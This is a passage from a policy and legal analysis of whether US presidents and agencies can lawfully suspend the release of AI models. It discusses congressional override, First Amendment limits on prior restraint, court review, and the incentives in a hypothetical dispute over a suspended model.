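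In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepted that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict AI models. It feared that an administration could misuse this power in secret, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It therefore wanted any restriction, whatever its legal basis, to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It wanted the same safeguards for open-weight models.

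The July bills partly provide the first two. The FRONTIER Act would make final orders public but not provisional ones, so a 45-day suspension could end before the public saw the government's reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only a report to Congress. Neither bill has an override.

Congress would find it hard to override a restriction. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own members alone. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. To lift a restriction that the president wanted to keep, Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses. A better rule would end the restriction on a fixed date unless Congress voted to extend it.

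Congress is also unlikely to move quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. The November elections changed who would control Congress, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) pointed out that Trump could still veto its laws. The threat of a freight stoppage in 2022 gave legislators a deadline they could not ignore, but a delay to one company's model would rarely create such a deadline.

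### What American law allows

A president needs legal authority to impose a hold. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not seize them without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress had considered a seizure power in 1947 but chose the Taft-Hartley Act's 80-day injunction instead. An administration that wants to hold back AI models can try to stretch an existing statute, as the Commerce Department did with export controls, but a law written for the purpose would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

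Even with a statute, the First Amendment may limit what officials can do. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified such an order.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), two federal appeals courts held that computer code can be protected speech. But the *Corley* court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, and a hold on a model that writes working cyberattacks looks similar. Holding a model because of its political answers would look like censorship, and the Center for American Progress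 worried that officials might secretly demand changes to those answers as a condition of release. A developer that wants to publish open weights probably has a better free-speech argument than one that sells access to a model on its own computers, because it is only publishing.

If courts treated a hold as a prior restraint, its length would become a legal problem. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to go to court promptly and prove its case there, and allowed only a brief restraint in the meantime. Under the illustrative procedure, a hold can run 65 days past the planned release without a judge's approval. Congress could reduce the risk by making the agency seek that approval within a few days of its objection. The judge would decide only whether there was enough evidence to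 justify a short hold, leaving the remaining questions to the experts.

The FRONTIER Act is open to the same objection. It lets a developer go to court early to argue that the secretary's authority or the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional. The Act is less clear about whether a developer can also go early if it accepts the law but thinks a particular order violates its right to speak.

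Court review also has limits. A judge deciding whether an order is arbitrary checks whether officials considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and may uphold a decision the judge would not have made. The main benefit of review may come before a case reaches court, because officials who expect a judge to read their reasons have to write them down.

### One dispute, four endings

In a hypothetical dispute like the one over Fable, an agency suspends a public model after learning of a jailbreak. The developer thinks the danger is minor, but it could build a stricter filter in ten days. The filter would also block some harmless requests and drive away some customers. A mediator and a panel start work at once, the panel reports on day 30, and the procedure ends on day 44.

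Suppose the model would otherwise sell steadily for another 180 days before a better one replaced it. If the developer accepts the filter immediately, it loses ten days of sales while building the filter, plus a share *s* of sales over the remaining 170 days, for a total of 10 + 170*s* days of sales. The developer should accept if that is less than it expects to lose by refusing.

| Ending | Expected loss from refusing | Largest loss of customers worth accepting on day one |
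|---|---|---|
| Developer may release on day 44 | 44 days of sales | 20% |
| Order lapses on day 44 unless a court renews it for 90 days, with a 50% chance of renewal | 89 days | About 46% |
| Regulator may block the model indefinitely | Up to 180 days | Almost any |
| Congress decides | Depends on what Congress will probably do | Depends on the same guess |

If the developer may release the model anyway, it will agree to a modest filter but not a drastic one. The agency has 44 days to get what it can, so it should share its evidence early and drop its weaker demands. It should also spend the time repairing vulnerable systems, because the model may come back unchanged.

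A filter that costs 5 per cent of sales is well worth accepting at the start, but by day 27 a developer that has not begun building it would do slightly better to wait for the deadline. The panel's report would arrive three days too late to change its mind. A developer that built the filter early, as insurance, could switch it on after the report and still gain by settling. So the panel should publish its first test results within about two weeks, and the mediator should press the developer to start fixing the system before the two sides agree that repairs are needed.

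When a regulator can block the model indefinitely, the developer will accept almost anything, and the agency has little reason to hurry or to explain which demand matters most. The actual dispute in June, when Anthropic accepted stricter filters than it thought necessary, was closest to this ending. The modest filter in this example would probably have gone in under any of the four endings. The ending would matter more for a larger demand, such as one official's wish to keep Fable locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, because a regulator with blocking power could make the developer wait that long.

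A court's power to renew the order would put useful pressure on both sides. The agency would have to start testing on day one to have evidence that could persuade a judge on day 44. The developer could not just wait for the deadline, but it would have a realistic chance of winning if the danger was as minor as it believed. However, both sides would spend part of the pause preparing for court, and might tell the mediator less for fear of helping their opponent's case. Congress should therefore make anything said in mediation inadmissible.

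If Congress made the final decision, the parties would behave much as the railways and unions did in 2022. Once the panel reported, the side it favoured would stop making concessions and ask Congress to adopt the report. If neither side expected Congress to act in time, the outcome would depend on what happened to the hold without a vote. A hold that continued until Congress lifted it would work like a regulator's block, while one that expired would work like the developer's right to release.

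These figures include only the developer's sales, not the harm from releasing a dangerous model. For the rare model that the panel finds catastrophically dangerous, a court-renewed order would be a sensible way to extend the hold. The agency would ask a judge for up to 90 more days, using the panel's published finding as its main evidence, and would have to prove its case again for each further extension.
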